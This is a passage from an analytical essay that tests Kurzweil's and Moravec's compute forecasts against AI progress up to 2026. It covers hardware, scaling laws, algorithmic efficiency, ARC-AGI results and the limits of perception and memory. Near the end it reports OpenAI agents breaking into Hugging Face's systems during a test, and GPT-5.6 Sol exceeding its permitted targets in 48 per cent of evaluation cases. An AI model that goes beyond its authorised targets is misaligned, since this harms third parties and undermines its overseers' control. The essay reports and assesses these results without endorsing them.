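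To show that simulated neurons *cannot* produce one of these abilities, researchers would need a simulation whose cells responded like real ones, chemical signals included, and which had suitable senses, a body and a chance to learn. If it still lacked the ability, they would have reason to suspect that something in the brain cannot be computed, as Nicolelis believes. None of the projects comes close to meeting those conditions. The largest had random or statistical wiring, and the most faithful covered only a tiny piece of tissue or an insect's reflexes. Their failures show only that nobody has yet reproduced most of perception, long-term memory or judgement. The successes are limited too, since a method that predicts how a fly feeds may not work for a brain with 600,000 times as many neurons, most of them many steps away from any sense organ or muscle.

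## 2012 to 2026: Trained networks on computers near the brain's estimated power

Most of the progress towards human abilities since 2012 has come from artificial neural networks that copy very little of the brain. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained such a network, AlexNet, to recognise objects in photographs. In a contest that year, its five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Together the cards could do about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

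Computers have since passed several of the estimates of the brain's processing power. Unlike most of the large simulations, trained networks also do tasks on which they can be compared with humans.

### What $1,000 bought in 2019 and buys now

Kurzweil's hardware forecast is the easiest part to check. The table compares two graphics cards for home computers, each with a starting list price of about $1,000, with the B200, a chip that Nvidia sells to data centres for about $30,000 to $40,000. The speeds are Nvidia's peak figures in operations per second, which real programs seldom reach. These chips run faster on numbers with fewer digits, and neural networks work well with less precise arithmetic.

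| Chip | Released | Speed with 32-bit numbers | Speed with shorter numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) |
| GeForce RTX 5080 | 2025 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹⁴ (4-bit) |
| B200 | 2024 | 7.5 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) |

In 2019, $1,000 bought at best the 10¹⁴ that Moravec estimated for the brain, which is about a tenth of the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought probably enough and about a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶. So the forecast came true by Moravec's estimate but not by Kurzweil's own. The newer $1,000 card comes close to 10¹⁵, and a single B200 delivers nine times that, but neither reaches Kurzweil's figure.

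One reason for the shortfall is that prices fell more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He had assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every year. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. From 2005 to 2019, doubling every year would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 16,000, whereas doubling every sixteen months multiplies it by only about 1,400.

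In an interview for la Repubblica's *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024), Kurzweil said that Nvidia's B200 chip performs 500 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. This figure is generous, because for a $40,000 chip it implies 2 × 10¹⁶, which matches Nvidia's advertised maximum for 4-bit numbers when the chip can also skip zeros. Even from this starting point, if performance per dollar doubled every sixteen months, $1,000 would not buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second until 2030, ten years later than he had expected. The 10¹⁷ he had expected in the early 2030s would arrive in about 2035.

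Kurzweil's 2024 book credits a single Google A3 virtual machine with 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is probably a mistake. Google had advertised that speed for a whole supercomputer built from such machines. A single machine has eight chips and performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

### Spending computation on finding the program

In Kurzweil's original plan, researchers would find the software of intelligence by studying the brain, and computers would then run it. Training uses the computer to find the software as well. For a language model, a network that predicts text, it works like this:

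1. The programmers choose the layout of the network and set its weights at random.
2. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The lower the probability of the right token, the larger the error.
4. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.
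5. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

A network can learn language without anyone stating the rules of grammar or knowing how a brain applies them. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil explains that hand-written rules ran into trouble because five rules can combine in 31 ways and ten in 1,023, so as a system grows, each new rule is more likely to cause a mistake somewhere else. He also reports that a network can learn to be well over 90 per cent accurate even if only 60 per cent of the labels on its training examples are right, because random errors tend to cancel out.

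The cost is easy to estimate. Each token requires about two operations per weight to make the prediction, and about four more to work out the corrections:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

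### More computation than a human life

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds) of growing up and learning. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times as many, to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

GPT-4 could answer examination questions in more subjects than any one person has studied. But METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, later put GPT-4's 50 per cent time horizon at 3.5 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on METR tasks that would take a skilled person that long. Most of those tasks were in software. A thirty-year-old with the right training can keep working on one problem for months.

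If the training took about three months, as unconfirmed reports suggest, OpenAI's computers averaged about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 2,500 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s estimated for a brain. They ran a general learning method on an enormous amount of text, a much better use of the power than the random wiring of some large brain simulations. The trained model still fell far short of a person at sustained work, which is strong evidence that processing power is not sufficient.

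The factor of twenty depends on several assumptions:

- The brain may not do 10¹⁵ operations per second. On Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶, thirty years of thinking comes to about the same as GPT-4's training. On Moravec's 10¹⁴, the training used some 200 times as much as the brain.
- OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so Epoch AI had to infer it from incomplete information.
- A baby's brain does not start from random weights. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 report on forecasting AI, put the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ operations. If even a tiny part of that counts as the brain's own training, GPT-4 had much less than a human.
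- GPT-4 uses far less power to answer a question than its makers used to train it. Unconfirmed reports say that about 280 billion of its weights are active for each token. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than Moravec's estimate for the brain.

GPT-4 in use may have had less processing power than a brain, so someone who thinks power is enough could argue that it only needed more. But running the same network on a faster machine would have given the same answers sooner, a point McCarthy had made about the computers of the 1970s. To use the extra power, GPT-4 would have needed more weights or a way to do more useful work on each question, and either would have changed the software.

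### The case for computation

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found the study of learning by reward, made the best-known case for relying on computation in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods that made better use of faster computers eventually outperformed those programs. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex, so researchers should build in only methods for discovering them.

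If Sutton is right, Kurzweil was wrong to expect the software to come mainly from studying the brain's several hundred regions. But Sutton still thought the choice of method mattered, and he favoured methods that turn extra processing power into better performance. A faster computer does not make every program work. The random network from the K computer would have stayed useless at a thousand times the speed.

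Research on language models quantified his argument. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so companies could estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it.

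More computation can also help when a model answers a question. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. With 172 times as much computation for each puzzle, it scored 87.5 per cent. The gain depended on having a model that could use the extra computation.

Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but not whether it will be able to manage a project or notice a bad instruction, so they are limited as evidence about Kurzweil's claim. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that language models were a poor example of his lesson because they learn mainly by imitating text that people wrote. He wanted systems that learn from the results of their own actions.

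### The case for better methods

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed how much an improvement in method can achieve without more computation. Their team at DeepMind fitted the prediction error, L, to the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 ÷ D⁰·²⁸

The first term is the error that would remain in a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two are the error added by having too few weights and too little data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of about 1.99. The team then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Chinchilla used nearly the same training compute as Gopher but divided it better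 between weights and data, so it beat Gopher on most tests and needed a quarter of the compute to run.

Algorithmic progress is the general name for improvements that give the same capability for less computation. Researchers agree that it has been fast, but their estimates of the rate differ widely:

- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months for each halving.
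- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied how much it costs to reach a given score on a test. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold gain each year to better algorithms.
- Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how quickly later models matched the scores of earlier ones with less training compute. He got factors of 16 to 60 a year, depending on which index of ability he used.

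Compounded over five years, a threefold yearly gain makes methods about 240 times as efficient, and a sixtyfold gain makes them almost 800 million times as efficient. The estimates differ partly because of what the researchers measured. It is much easier to match an ability that another model already has, partly because developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Scher's high figures are therefore little evidence of how fast better methods produce abilities that no machine has had before.

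A second paper from Gundlach's group, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), suggests that computation and methods cannot be separated cleanly. Others had reported a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, but the improvements the team tested individually on small models explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with computation, so it would have looked like a modest improvement on the computers of 2007. This supports Hall's suspicion that slow machines had led researchers to overlook good methods.

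Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Among the best models, 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance were associated with differences in training compute. Among less capable models, methods mattered much more, and two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. The leading companies all use similar methods, and a factor they share cannot explain differences between them, so the result for the best models does not mean that methods contribute only 10 to 20 per cent of progress.

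GPT-5 is an exception. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained it in 2025 with less computation than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, yet GPT-5 was clearly better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI had put more of its effort into teaching GPT-5 to reason after the initial training on text.

### One model with two scores

A test from September 2026 isolates the effect of organisation unusually well, because the network stayed the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave it to OpenAI's newest model with two different harnesses, the arrangements for passing information between the game and the network. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per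 cent with the other.

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter used features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories to fit in the model's input.

The improvement would be weak evidence for organisation if the second arrangement had used much more computation. ARC Prize's costs suggest the opposite:

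| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. It also cut token use by 49 per cent on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved both with and without it. Dollars and tokens are only rough measures of computation, but both fell. Without its earlier reasoning, Astra seems to have spent much of its time redoing it.

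Organisation therefore made a large difference without extra computation, as one would expect from Kurzweil's claim. But the change in organisation was modest, and it worked only because a very expensive training run had already produced a network that could use its old reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warned against the most widely repeated comparison, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores came from different tests, so the gap combines the effects of a better network and a better harness.

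In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The model thus supplied some of the missing software itself. This comes close to Hall's program that learns and extends itself, although Astra's weights did not change as it played.

### Kurzweil's view since 2024

In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil favoured other methods over neural networks. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he credits networks with many layers for all the most spectacular recent advances in AI. He recalls a 1964 visit to Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer network. The network recognised printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that more layers would solve this, but died in 1971 before he could test the idea. According to Kurzweil, many-layered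 networks stayed impractical until the mid-2010s, when "hardware advances finally unlocked their latent potential".

This account is closer to Moravec's than to the one Kurzweil gave in 2005. In it, the main idea had existed for half a century and lacked only computing power. Kurzweil also writes that the approach lets people "solve problems without understanding them", and that researchers devised it before they knew in detail how biological networks are organised. His earlier schedule had depended on that knowledge. He still describes deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, but a resemblance noticed afterwards doesn't show that researchers copied the brain's design.

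His later accounts of the 2029 forecast leave out the brain. In a talk from March 2025, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he said that he had used the price trend in computing to predict human-level intelligence by 2029. In his books, he had used that trend to date only the hardware, and had based the date for the software on the reverse engineering of the brain. He still treated software as a separate factor in the talk, describing the total gain in computation as "hardware times software". Under this formula, if methods become a thousand times as efficient, a machine needs only a thousandth of the processing power. The formula therefore sets no fixed threshold for processing power, which fits badly with the idea that a machine must match the brain.

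Kurzweil kept his 2029 date while many forecasters moved towards it. By his account, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus was between the 2040s and 2050s when he began the 2024 book, and had moved to 2029 by May 2022. He told Science Friday that he saw no reason to change the prediction but that it would probably come true sooner. Lee Bo-hee (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun* that Kurzweil told a San Francisco conference in April 2026 that the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be vague, but that it would arrive by 2029 at the latest. He was writing a book for that year titled *AGI Is Here!* When he asked, Google's Gemini described some of the book's unpublished ideas, which he took as a sign of creativity. This is weak evidence, because Gemini could have derived much of what it described from his earlier books.

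Whether Kurzweil is right depends partly on how human-level ability is defined. His standard in 1999 and 2005 was the Turing test, but in an October 2024 interview it was matching or beating any human at anything, which is far harder. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations when it had instructions to play a shy young person who uses slang, and in 36 per cent when it did not. The result fits a remark in Kurzweil's book that a program would have to hide some of its abilities to pass. It does not settle his bet with Mitchell Kapor, because the bet's rules give each judge two hours with each candidate.

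The 2024 book also says AI still lacked contextual memory and common sense reasoning, according to Blinkist's *The Singularity Is Nearer Book Summary*. Kurzweil's most recent remarks are more confident. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published in November, he said that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done". Language models plainly use language well, but whether they have purposes of their own is much more disputed, and he offered no test for it.

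### Perception

In about 2015, networks overtook people at naming the main object in a photograph. In the contest that AlexNet had won, a trained person's error rate was about 5 per cent, and the best network's was 3.6 per cent. The networks used no model of the visual cortex beyond the general idea of successive layers that respond to increasingly large and complicated patterns.

Seeing also involves working out how the parts of a scene relate to one another, which models do unevenly. On ClockBench, a September 2025 test of reading clocks with hands, people got 89 per cent right and the best model 13 per cent. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best model at about 50 per cent the following spring. Despite this rapid progress, models that solved olympiad mathematics problems still misread clocks about half the time. Extra computation had not improved all abilities together,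 as it might have if they depended on processing power alone.

The notes Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3 show a more flexible kind of perception. For games it had never seen, it reduced each scene to a code listing the objects, their coordinates and the effect of each control. But the games consist of coloured squares and follow fixed rules, with no glare, clutter or partly hidden objects.

Using perception to guide action is harder still. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, programs controlled a simulated robot through 50 household chores, and the winner scored 26 per cent even with credit for partly finished work. Kurzweil had counted moving through the physical world among the abilities of a human-level machine. Far less training data is available for robots than for language models, and this may explain more of the difference in performance than any lack of processing power.

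### Memory

A language model's weights hold what it learned in training, and its context holds the text it is working on. The memory in the weights can be remarkably exact. Researchers at Stanford and other universities found in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, had memorised much of the first Harry Potter book, although no part of the network contains a copy of the text. This is a counterexample to Epstein's view that a system that merely changes in an orderly way has stored nothing.

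The context is less reliable. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI, tested 18 models in 2025 and found that they made more mistakes as their input grew longer, even when the task stayed simple. A model can have room for a whole book and still fail to relate a remark in one chapter to another chapter. Kurzweil used the term "contextual memory" for roughly this ability to relate one part to another.

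Most deployed models also have nothing like the process by which a person turns experience into lasting skill, because their weights stay fixed after training. Products that seem to remember a customer usually save notes and insert them into the next conversation. Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a system can lose when it has to rely on notes alone, and its higher score shows that engineers can recover much of that loss over the length of a game. Neither setup tested whether a model could improve at a job over several months, as a new employee does.

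### Judgement

Hubert Dreyfus expected machines to fail to recognise what matters in a situation. ARC-AGI-3 tests this, because nobody tells the player what the goal is or which objects are important. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had set this human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median among those who finished each level. A network with no body or upbringing therefore found out what was relevant in fewer actions than most people did. Dreyfus could reply that relevance is much easier to discover in these games than in ordinary life, because each game has a single hidden goal and always responds in the same way to the same move. ARC Prize acknowledged that the games lack the complexity of the real world, and did not claim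 that Astra was AGI.

ARC-AGI-2, the earlier test in the same series, had been hard for cheap systems only a year before. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a competition with tight limits on computing power. The best team scored 24 per cent, at 20 cents a task, on puzzles that people can solve without training.

The evidence from professional work is mixed. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professional in 83 per cent of comparisons. But somebody had already defined each task and supplied the relevant documents, and doing that is a large part of what people mean by judgement.

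In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and answered requests sensibly, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave a discount to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of its customers. It had the concept of a discount and could do the arithmetic, but it failed to work out that the offer made no sense for this shop. Later versions, with better tools and a second model supervising, mostly stopped losing money, though customers could still talk them into bad deals.

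Judgement also includes knowing when to stop. After its agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the targets it has permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra did so in none. These figures come from Astra's maker, which knew what failure it was trying to correct, and a model that scores zero on one test may still exceed its permissions elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that further training can change this kind of behaviour considerably.

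### Whether the brain's power was necessary

Some skills don't require the brain's processing power, although Kurzweil also claimed that a machine needs it to be as intelligent as a person. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model that fits on a good laptop, writes working programs and solves difficult mathematics problems. Only 3.6 billion of its weights are active for each token, so producing 50 tokens a second takes about 3.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. That is less than a two-hundredth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and close to the 10¹¹ that Hall attributed to Minsky.

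Other programs manage with even less. In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, described a network with only 7 million weights that solved about 45 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by repeatedly revising its own answer. Unlike a language model, it can do nothing else, so it resembles the pocket calculator in Moravec's comparison.

The answer changes if one counts the computing power used to find the software. Training gpt-oss-20b took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, judging by OpenAI's figures for processor time. Running it continuously for thirty years would take about 3.4 × 10²⁰, nearly a thousand times fewer. Given enough memory, hardware from well before 2019 could have run the model for someone who already had the weights, but nobody could have found the weights by this method without far more powerful machines. Moravec's argument that computing power speeds up the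 search for programs has held up better than the idea that the finished program needs a machine as powerful as a brain.

Nobody yet knows how much processing power a machine with the full range of human abilities would need. The small models know less and make more mistakes than the large ones, and the companies with the best models do not publish their size. The brain still uses far less energy and learns language from far fewer words. A single B200 draws about 1,000 watts, some fifty times as much as a brain. ARC Prize calculated that the energy a player's brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of more than 200 billion. By these measures, engineers have not yet matched the brain's methods of learning, even on computers that can do more operations per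 second.
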